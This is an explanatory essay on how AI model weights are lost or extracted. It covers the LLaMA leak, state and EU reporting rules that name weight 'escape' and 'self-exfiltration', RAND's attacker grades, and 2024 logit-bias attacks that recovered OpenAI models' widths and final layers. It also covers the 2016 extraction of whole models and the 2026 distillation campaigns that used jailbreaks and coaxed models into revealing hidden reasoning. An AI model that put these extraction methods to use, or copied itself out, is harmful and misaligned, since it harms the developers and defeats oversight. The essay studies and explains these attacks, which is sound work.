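In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta said that some people had tried to get round its approval process, and it sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies or tools for fetching them. The press called it a leak and hardly anyone called it a theft, although the files in this case were weights.

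Neither permission nor intent explains the difference between the two cases. If the person who posted the LLaMA link had received the files through Meta's programme, as most accounts assume, they were in much the same position as Ding, with permission to hold the material but not to pass it on. The poster also acted deliberately, since nobody sets up a public download of several large files by mistake.

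The two cases differ more in who received the files and what the taker wanted. Ding kept Google's documents to himself to benefit his own company, while the LLaMA poster made the weights public and, as far as anyone knows, earned nothing from it. Reporters would probably have written about a leak at Google if Ding had posted his 14,000 pages on 4chan, and about stolen weights if an approved researcher had quietly sold LLaMA to one of Meta's competitors. In ordinary usage, whether people call something a leak or a theft seems to depend most on who receives the files, and then on the taker's motive.

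Motive also carries some legal weight. A prosecutor in the LLaMA case would have had to show that the poster intended an economic benefit for someone other than Meta. The people who downloaded the model did benefit, but proving that the poster intended this is harder than proving that a man with a startup intended to profit. Meta would also have had to defend its approval process as a reasonable way to keep a secret. A company can share a trade secret under a restrictive agreement without necessarily losing protection, but each additional recipient makes the claim harder to sustain.

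Calling the incident a "leak" drew attention to Meta's own choices. In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to the company asking how it had assessed the risks before releasing the model. The following month Meta, no longer trying to keep the weights private, let anyone download the successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

### How three sets of rules describe the loss of weights

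Trade-secret law protects the owners of model weights. Legislators who worry about dangerous models have a different concern, which is that a developer that loses control of the weights can no longer switch the model off or restrict its use. Three recent sets of rules address this loss of control in different terms.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within fifteen days. These include "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only if it results in death or bodily injury.

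New York's RAISE Act originally had a longer list of reportable events. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 and the governor signed that December covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights. Developers had 72 hours to report such an event if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The governor signed the act on the understanding that it would be amended. The amendments, enacted in 2026 before the act took effect, replaced the list with a definition close to California's but kept the 72-hour deadline.

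The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models commit to guard against "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". They also commit to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. One example in the code is the exfiltration of weights, including "self-exfiltration", in which the model itself copies them.

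| What happens to the weights | California, SB 53 | New York, as first signed | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Reportable if someone dies or is injured | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | A risk to guard against; reportable as a serious breach |
| Exfiltration | Reportable on the same condition | Not named, though "theft" and "misappropriation" cover most cases | Reportable as a serious breach |
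| Theft | Not named; falls under exfiltration | Named | A risk to guard against; reportable if it is a serious breach |
| Inadvertent release | Not named | Named | Covered in part by "unauthorised releases" |
| Escape | Not named; exfiltration or loss of control may apply | Named | Covered by "self-exfiltration" |

Suppose an engineer copies the weights of an unreleased frontier model to a drive and sells it to a rival company, and nobody is physically harmed. This loss is far more serious than any Ding caused. Under the EU code, the developer would have five days to report it. Under New York's first text, it would have had three, provided that the loss raised the risk of critical harm. In California, the theft is not a critical safety incident because nobody was injured, and the same now appears to be true in New York. An injury requirement is a poor fit for stolen weights because the harm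 may come months later, when a warning would be of little use.

An employee might also publish the same file by mistake, and strangers might download it. New York's first text clearly covered this as an "inadvertent release". California's wording covers it only if the downloads count as unauthorised access and somebody is hurt. It is also unclear whether the EU code applies. A release that nobody approved is presumably unauthorised, but a company could argue that a mistake without an attacker is not a cybersecurity breach. The AI Act's recitals are clearer, because they mention "accidental model leakage" separately from theft.

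Neither real case would fall under these rules. Ding took no weights, and LLaMA was too small. Its largest version took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations to train, while the two American laws start at 10²⁶ and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵.

### RAND's ranking of attackers

The rules above classify an event after it has happened, but a developer choosing its defences needs to know who might attack. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways of attacking a developer to get its weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws, and assessed which attackers could plausibly carry out each one. Their threat model has five grades of attacker.

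| Grade | Typical attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's cyber agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
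| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

Each grade has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL3 can probably stop attackers of the third grade but should not expect to stop those of the fourth. Using these levels, a developer that claims its weights are secure has to specify which attackers it can stop, so others can check the claim. For the middle levels, Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and running a programme against insider threats. They thought SL5 was not yet achievable and would need help from governments.

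Ding's case shows why insiders are in the third grade, alongside syndicates with a million dollars to spend. He had no hacking team and used an app that came with his laptop, but he already had access that an outsider would have to spend money to get. His method also suggests that weights are in one respect easier to guard than documents. A weights file is so large that limiting how fast data can leave the developer's systems would slow a thief down long enough for somebody to notice.

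Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections with its model Claude Opus 4. It said the new standard did not aim to stop the most sophisticated state attackers or insiders. Google DeepMind used RAND's levels directly in the February 2025 version of its safety framework and recommended higher levels as a model acquires more dangerous abilities. An earlier version of the EU code also referred to SL3. Under the final text, each signatory sets its own security goal, which must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers.

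RAND's scheme has no grade for the person who posted LLaMA's weights, who may have needed only an approved application. A company that hands out its weights on request has already let the recipient past every security measure the scheme lists.

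## Model parameters recovered through an API, called both stealing and leaking

Every answer from a model carries a little information about its weights. In March 2024, two research teams showed within days of each other that outsiders could work out some of a commercial model's parameters from its replies, without copying a file or breaking into a server. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, presented this as an attack and worked with providers to make it harder. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used the same mathematics but suggested that providers might choose not to prevent it.

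The two teams seem to have made the discovery independently. Carlini's group, mostly at Google DeepMind, gave its timeline in a blog post also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The group had the idea in 2020, realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs, and warned the affected providers that December. Finlayson's group, at the University of Southern California, collected its data from OpenAI between 1 and 19 February 2024, before the other paper came out. Each team describes the other's work as concurrent. In the finished papers, however, Finlayson and colleagues discuss OpenAI's reaction to the Carlini group's findings, and Carlini and colleagues cite the other paper as a sign that malicious people would have found the flaw too. The mathematical fact behind both papers had been in the literature since 2018.

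### Why the scores reveal a model's width

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it converts the text so far into a hidden vector, a list of h numbers, where h is the model's "width". The final layer multiplies this vector by a fixed table of weights, W, which has h columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

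The vocabulary is much larger than h. Meta's LLaMA models have 32,000 tokens and values of h between 4,096 and 8,192, so they compute 32,000 scores from a few thousand numbers, and the scores can't all vary independently.

The same thing happens in a very small model with five words and two hidden numbers, a and b (h = 2).

| Word | Row of W | Score | Prompt A (a = 3, b = 1) | Prompt B (a = 1, b = 2) | Prompt C (a = 2, b = −1) |
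|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim | 1, 0 | a | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| policy | 0, 1 | b | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| paid | 1, 1 | a + b | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| refused | 1, −1 | a − b | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| pending | 2, 1 | 2a + b | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose an outsider sees only the scores in the last three columns. Subtracting B from A gives C in every row, so C adds no new information. Nor will any later prompt, because its five scores will always be a mixture of A's and B's. The rank of a table is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. Here the rank stays at 2 however many prompts the outsider tries, so the outsider can infer that h = 2.

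Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of others. Both teams therefore computed singular values, which measure how far the collected answers spread in each independent direction, and looked for where these values suddenly drop almost to zero. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop almost exactly at the 2,048th value. They needed slightly more than 2,048 score lists to see it, because with fewer, every list still adds a new direction.

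### What stays undetermined

The outsider can also recover much of W. Columns A and B, placed side by side, make a table of five rows and two columns that works as a final layer. With this table, the hidden vector for prompt A changes from (3, 1) to (1, 0) and the one for prompt C changes from (2, −1) to (1, −1), but every score stays the same. The recovered table is the true W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two table, G. More queries won't reveal G, because a model with the altered table and matching hidden vectors would give identical answers to every prompt. Carlini and colleagues proved that exact recovery of W is impossible for ordinary transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models.

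Four of the ten numbers in W are therefore free. The other six are in effect the rules that connect the scores: "paid" is the sum of "claim" and "policy", "refused" is their difference, and "pending" is twice "claim" plus "policy". Finlayson and colleagues call the set of all score lists that obey such rules the model's image. In a model with a width of 4,096 and 100,000 tokens, about 17 million of the 410 million numbers are free, or 4%.

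Carlini and colleagues discuss two ways to narrow this gap. Under further assumptions about the model, the number of unknowns falls by roughly half, but they have no efficient algorithm for achieving this. If the provider stores each weight in only four or eight bits, just one choice of G should produce properly rounded numbers, but finding it is a type of problem that is very hard in general.

The method also cannot recover any layer before the final one, because the argument about rank works only for a plain multiplication and the earlier layers include nonlinear steps. In the largest LLaMA model, the final layer has about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total.

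### Getting the scores out of an API

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned complete score lists. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a "logit bias" of between −100 and 100 to the scores of up to 300 tokens, for example to ban a word. Together, these two features were enough to recover the complete lists.

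In the small model above, "pending" has the highest score for prompt A, 7. To find the relative score of "policy", the outsider gives it a bias of 10, which raises its score from 1 to 11. The API now reports log probabilities of about −0.02 for "policy" and −4.02 for "pending". Softmax has shifted both by the same amount, so the biased score of "policy" must be 4 above the score of "pending". Subtracting the bias of 10 puts the original score of "policy" 6 below that of "pending". The outsider repeats this for every word to get all the scores relative to the top word's. The absolute level stays unknown but doesn't affect the probabilities.

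One of the five log probabilities must serve as the reference, so each query yields four new scores. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries for a single prompt. Finding only the width takes fewer queries, since any set of more than h tokens is enough.

The attack still works when the API hides log probabilities. The outsider can raise a token's bias until the model switches to that token, and the bias at which it switches gives the gap between that token's score and the score of the model's original choice. Carlini and colleagues' best method of this kind needed 3.7 queries for each score, compared with a quarter of a query when they could see log probabilities.

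### The widths and layers the teams found

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six open models, whose widths they could check. For five of them, the result was within one of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, and they found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions. They then attacked five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
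|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the team not to publish those of the two newest models. The team chose not to recover the layers whose costs are marked as estimates, to keep those weights secure. For ada and babbage, the team found that the recovered layer matched the real one almost perfectly after accounting for G, and then deleted the data.

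Finlayson and colleagues studied a different version of gpt-3.5-turbo, whose API gave slightly different numbers for the same prompt. They collected nearly 6,000 score lists and saw the singular values drop somewhere between 4,600 and 4,650, but published an estimated width of 4,096. They reasoned that faulty data could only push the figure up, and that widths are traditionally powers of two. The first reason is sound, but the second is weaker, since several models have widths that aren't powers of two, including babbage-002 (1,536), GPT-2 XL (1,600) and two LLaMA models (5,120 and 6,656). From their estimate they suggested that the model had around seven billion active parameters, because other models of that width do. They couldn't confirm the width, whereas the team that studied the other version had confirmation but couldn't publish its figure.

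### How the providers responded

Google changed its API after the usual 90 days' notice, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. According to the *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* blog post, both limited requests that combine a logit bias with log probabilities. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack costs about ten times as much when the two can't be used together, so a $200 attack would cost about $2,000. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so the attack didn't work on its models.

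The team also considered defences that no provider is known to have adopted. A provider could add noise to the scores, which would make them less useful to honest users, or replace the bias with a list of banned tokens. It could also pad the final layer with extra columns of random noise, so that an attacker measures the wrong width. In a test, this padding made GPT-2 Small appear to be 1,024 wide.

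Finlayson and colleagues doubted that providers needed to do anything. They preferred to see these capabilities as "features", because customers can use a model's image to check what they are buying. If the scores change but the image doesn't, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or some earlier part of the model. If the image changes too, the provider has altered the final layer, perhaps by retraining the whole model. An auditor could also catch a company selling access to someone else's open model in breach of its licence, although the company could avoid detection by retraining the model slightly.

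They also noticed that any defence that relies on cost becomes weaker once somebody has paid to find a model's image. Each new score list then takes about 800 API calls instead of 20,000, because a few thousand scores determine all the rest, just as two determined the other three in the small model. Whoever found the image could publish it for everyone to use.

### What researchers have done with it since

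Later work has mostly applied this geometry to other assets. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses it for inversion, which means reconstructing a hidden prompt from a model's outputs. The attacker wants the prompt and uses the final layer only to get it. As many well-chosen output values as the final hidden vector has entries are enough to recover that vector, up to an unknown linear transformation, so an inversion program can work from a few thousand numbers without losing information.

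*What do your logits know?* (2026) examined how much information survives from the hidden vector to the printed answer. The experiments used yes-or-no questions and first kept only the top two scores, then progressively more. Even the short lists of top scores that real APIs return revealed information that one would expect to stay hidden. "Leak" suits this finding well because the scores reveal the information without the elaborate querying that the 2024 attacks required.

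Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2026) returned to identifying models in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. They showed that a model's outputs lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse, a tighter restriction than the flat image, and that this ellipse can serve as the model's signature. They describe the field as "forensic", a word that covers both extracting hidden details and identifying a model by its outputs. In a lecture that April, *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, Finlayson (2026) still listed "stealing" as one part of language model forensics, next to signatures and inversion.

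Some researchers have returned to copying whole models. Promptfoo's *Logit Leakage Model Clone*, a security vendor's summary of a research paper, describes a two-stage attack that recovers the final layer with fewer than 10,000 queries and then replicates the model. The summary gives few details about how good the replica is, and it assumes an API that returns unrounded scores. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), a theoretical paper, studies whether an efficient algorithm can recover an entire model from queries, for a simplified class that includes the hidden Markov models of early language processing. Its introduction calls the task "model stealing" but notes that it can also be used for distillation, where the owner of a large model wants a smaller version.

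### Solving for a whole model in 2016

Recovering part of a model by solving equations was an established idea by 2024. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had recovered whole models this way from services that let customers train small models and charge others to use them.

Suppose the insurer has a model that estimates the probability that a claim needs checking by a person. Its only input is x, the number of claims the customer has made before. The model is a logistic regression, so it multiplies x by a slope w, adds an intercept b, and squeezes the result into a probability p:

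p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wx + b))

Anyone who sees p can recover wx + b, because ln(p / (1 − p)) = wx + b. At x = 0 the API returns 0.269. Since ln(0.269 / 0.731) is −1, the intercept b is −1. At x = 2 it returns 0.953, and ln(0.953 / 0.047) is 3, allowing for rounding. So 2w − 1 = 3, and the slope w is 2. After two queries the outsider has the entire model and can calculate, without another query, that a customer with one previous claim gets 0.731.

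Recovering a model with d inputs takes d + 1 queries, however much data its owner used to train it. Nothing like G remains unknown, because the outsider chooses x. G stays unknown for a language model because nobody outside the company sees the hidden vector.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves on the commercial services. Extracting their two-class logistic models took 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. One on Amazon's service took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original more than 99.9% of the time. When the model returned only a label, without probabilities, extraction took up to a hundred times as many queries, but the copies still agreed with the originals on over 99% of inputs.

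"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" uses "steal" to mean duplicating a model's functionality. It generally uses "leak" for what a model reveals about its training data. In one experiment with handwritten digits, the extracted model contained recognisable versions of the training images, so a single attack both stole the model and leaked the data.

### Three standards for a copy

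A copy can resemble the original in different ways. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguished three goals, from hardest to easiest:

- **Functional equivalence**: the copy gives the same output as the original for every possible input.
- **Fidelity**: the copy agrees with the original as often as possible on a chosen range of inputs.
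- **Task accuracy**: the copy gives the correct answer as often as possible, whether or not the original does.

High-fidelity and high-accuracy copies behave differently when the original makes mistakes. If the insurer's model wrongly approves every claim for a stolen bicycle, a high-fidelity copy does so too, while a high-accuracy copy flags the suspicious ones. A fraudster wants the high-fidelity copy because it shows which claims will get through, while a competitor wants the high-accuracy one. Jagielski and colleagues call the fraudster's motive reconnaissance and the competitor's motive theft, so for them "theft" describes why someone extracts a model and covers only some extractions.

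They ruled out an exact copy of the weights as a goal. In a common type of network, doubling the weights that lead into a neuron and halving those that lead out leaves every answer unchanged, so an attacker can't distinguish the two versions with any number of queries. This is the same kind of freedom as G. They recovered two-layer networks directly, apart from such changes. For larger models, they trained an imitation on the victim's answers. They used part of a public collection of 1.3 million images to attack a classifier that its owner had trained on a billion images.

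Later writers have blurred these definitions. Carlini and colleagues, two of whom were on the 2019 team, use only two of the goals in their 2024 paper and define fidelity as agreement on all inputs, which was the earlier definition of functional equivalence. NIST (2025) describes a functionally equivalent model as one with "similar performance at the prediction task", which is closer to task accuracy. It also says Jagielski and colleagues showed that extracting such a model is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is likely to exist. They proved NP-hardness for a different problem, checking whether two networks with known weights are equivalent. For extraction, they showed that some networks would take an impractical number of queries.

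### Two definitions of model extraction

NIST's glossary defines model extraction as an attack that extracts "details of the model architecture and/or parameters". MITRE's ATLAS entry Extract AI Model describes adversaries obtaining "a functional copy of a private model" by collecting its answers and training another model on them. NIST's definition is about learning details of the original model, while MITRE's is about obtaining a model that does the same job.

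| Result | Standard it meets | NIST's glossary | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The width of gpt-3.5-turbo | None of the three | Yes, a detail of the architecture | No, nothing that runs |
| The final layer of ada, apart from G | None of the three | Yes, parameters | No, nothing that runs |
| The insurer's logistic model | Functional equivalence | Yes, all the parameters | A functional copy, though nobody trained it |
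| An imitation trained on a classifier's answers | Fidelity or task accuracy | Doubtful, since it need not reveal any details | Yes |

NIST cites the 2024 attack on OpenAI's models as an example of model extraction, but the attack would have failed under the ATLAS entry, because the final layer it recovered can't run on its own. The imitation is the reverse case, a working model that may have a completely different architecture and reveal nothing about the original's weights. NIST's main text is looser than its glossary and also discusses rebuilt models, so an analyst would probably still classify an imitation as model extraction for lack of a better category. But someone who reads that "model extraction" has cost $20 could reasonably make the mistake of thinking that a working copy of ChatGPT costs that much.

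ATLAS also has two names for the same procedure. MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, reproduces an ATLAS entry on its page *Train Proxy via Replication*. The entry describes querying a model and training another on its answers, in almost the same words as Extract AI Model. The two entries differ in the adversary's purpose, which is to rehearse an attack on the proxy in the first and to keep the model in the second. A third entry, on D3FEND's *AI Intellectual Property Theft* page, refers to an adversary who has "stolen a model" by either exfiltration or extraction and can now use it without paying. That reasoning applies to an imitation of a model but not to a single layer.

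The draft compliance document *model extraction and theft*, from the security standards body HITRUST, quotes the NIST and ATLAS definitions one after the other and presents both as descriptions of one threat. It applies the threat only to predictive and rule-based models, which would leave out the language models that both 2024 teams attacked.

### What "steal" and "leak" suggest

The two papers follow the usual pattern of using "steal" when the focus is on a culprit and "leak" when it is on a flaw. Carlini and colleagues discuss an adversary, the adversary's budget and possible defences, including software that detects suspicious patterns of queries. Finlayson and colleagues make logits the subject of "leak" in their title, and warn that closed APIs may give providers "a false sense of security".

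Neither word fits very well. OpenAI approved the attacks on its models in advance, so "stealing" is a technical term here and doesn't imply a wrong. "Leak" wrongly suggests that the information gets out without effort. No ordinary customer would have found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo by accident, and recovering even ada's width took up to two million carefully designed queries.

"Leak" describes the cause more accurately than "steal", though. Carlini's team say in their blog post that the attack worked "because (and only because!)" a few providers offered the logit bias feature. The providers responded by changing that feature, as one would fix a leak. A provider that thought only about thieves might have banned a few accounts and left the feature available to other customers.

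The choice of word had little to do with how serious the teams thought the problem was. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer, and valued the result mainly as proof that precise extraction from a commercial model is possible. Finlayson and colleagues likewise thought that knowing a model's width would not help a competitor improve its own model. Carlini and colleagues left open whether such attacks add to the threat providers already face from distillation, which can work from the text of the answers alone, without log probabilities or a logit bias.

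## The 2026 dispute over distillation as attack or theft

Distillation takes less mathematics than recovering a layer of weights, and it is more useful to a competitor because it produces a working model. In 2026 American AI companies, and later the US government, accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an enormous scale. They called this an attack and sometimes theft. Others have called it a breach of contract or lawful learning, and some have pointed out that the American companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission.

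### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. Suppose the insurer wants a small, cheap model for sorting claims. Its engineers send 50,000 descriptions of claims to a large model and save the replies. A training program then gives the student each description and goes through the teacher's reply one word at a time. Before each word, the student assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's word a little more likely. After enough examples, the student answers much as the teacher would, even about claims that are new to both models.

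Training on answers alone wastes part of what the teacher computed. Suppose the teacher considers three one-word verdicts on a claim for a stolen bicycle and answers "approve". Two students are partway through their training:

| Verdict | Teacher | Student 1 | Student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| check | 35% | 35% | 5% |
| refuse | 5% | 5% | 35% |
| Penalty when training on the answer | | 0.51 | 0.51 |
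| Penalty when training on probabilities | | 0.82 | 1.41 |

When the program trains on the answer alone, the penalty is −ln q, where q is the student's probability for "approve". Both students get the same penalty, although the second badly overestimates the chance of a refusal. When the program trains on probabilities, the penalty is −Σ p ln q, which weights each verdict by the teacher's probability p. The second student then gets a larger penalty, and training corrects its estimate. The student learns more from each example this way, but only the teacher's owner has all the probabilities, and an outsider usually sees a handful at most.

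Engineers can also train the student on the teacher's reasoning, so that it learns to write out the steps (the policy covers bicycles away from home, the customer has a bank statement but no receipt) before giving a verdict. This matters most in mathematics and programming, where an answer alone shows little about how to reach it. This is one reason many providers hide their models' reasoning. The teacher can also score several of the student's answers, and reinforcement learning then makes the high-scoring kind more likely, so the student picks up the teacher's judgement without copying its text.

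AI companies distill their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three competitors of such attacks, but it also calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and says that leading laboratories routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models. The companies object to distillation by outsiders without permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines "adversarial distillation" as the "systematic and unauthorized use" of a model's output, including its reasoning, to build or improve a different model. This definition depends mostly on the word "unauthorized", because the technical procedure is the same with or without permission.

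### The accusations and the replies

According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. Computer Weekly quotes OpenAI as describing "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities" of American laboratories. Google reported a campaign that had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests, and called it intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

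Anthropic followed on 23 February with a much larger count of over 16 million exchanges through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had run "industrial-scale campaigns" to "illicitly extract Claude's capabilities to improve their own models", violating Anthropic's terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities sought | Link to the company, according to Anthropic |
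|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers; rewording politically sensitive questions | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision | Metadata matching senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and the timing of its product plans |

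DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produced reasoning for a student model to copy, but didn't reveal Claude's original reasoning. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Press reports put Anthropic's charge in stronger terms. The Hacker News (2026) changed "illicitly" to "illegally", and Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the laboratories of violating "corporate law". Anthropic had alleged a breach of its own rules, a more limited complaint.

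The White House joined the dispute on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill US frontier AI systems" in a memo quoted by Lawfare. According to the security association ASIS, he wrote that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking (tricks to get past a model's restrictions) to "expose proprietary information". Axios recast this as stealing in the headline of *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and the article also mentioned the prosecution of Linwei Ding.

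China's foreign ministry called the White House's description "slander", according to 4o4-ai's account of an Ars Technica report. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on the public web, which already contained AI-written text. Training on that text would be distillation in a loose sense, but it would not have required DeepSeek to open false accounts.

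In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign yet. In a letter to US senators, Anthropic named Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, reports Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Reuters saw the letter, in which Anthropic said Alibaba had "illicitly" extracted Claude's capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The alleged campaign involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities* (2026). That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make, so someone inspecting one account at a time could easily have missed the campaign.

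On 8 September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies accepted that distillation is legitimate in research but called these activities "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". They also said distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

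The advisory's summary accuses the companies of violating terms of use. Defense One used "steal" in its headline, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), while CyberScoop reported an accusation of "illegally" distilling.

OpenAI made its most specific accusation, about hidden reasoning, on 30 September. The campaign it described began at a low level in early July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that on 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts fitting the same pattern from 4,000 users, an average of only four each. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

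The company said the operators "did not break our encryption", get into a database or directly access customers' stored conversations. They had found a way to make the model reproduce its protected reasoning in readable form. Johnson's headline calls this an "encryption bypass". Both descriptions are accurate, because the encryption held but the operators got around it by talking to the model, which could read the protected reasoning. OpenAI has since fixed the bug, and it told other companies that their models had the same weakness.

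### How good the evidence is

Anthropic describes several kinds of evidence for its attributions, including internet addresses, payment methods and confirmation from other companies. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its account. OpenAI provides less evidence. It says people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, but that it is unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI cites no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. OpenAI said it was withholding further details for security reasons.

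The totals are also less precise than they look. Companies in China often reach Claude through resellers. Anthropic says one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic therefore had to judge which exchanges belonged to a campaign, and it gives no margin of error for its count.

The joint advisory has a more obvious problem with dates. NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the twelve, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller version were public by then. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, all after the period the agencies give.

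The agencies may have meant the updated versions of both models that DeepSeek released during 2025, and put the end of the period too early. But the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous, cannot have learned from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or most of the other models on the list. The error suggests that the agencies assembled the list carelessly, and it weakens their implication that distillation explains R1's success, though DeepSeek may still have distilled an American model.

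The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's weights in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone run and modify it, so learning from it does not require a fraudulent account. In the section on MiniMax, the agencies mention that the company used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write and analyse its own software. MiniMax may have had no right to use the tool, but this is how programmers normally use it, and it is not distillation.

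### How much a student gains

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of these companies' work. Anthropic says more cautiously that the laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. The number of questions a company asked shows how much it wanted the answers, but it doesn't measure the resulting improvement in its model.

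Token count is a misleading measure of the possible effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, because a small set of good examples late in training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 50,000 times as many.

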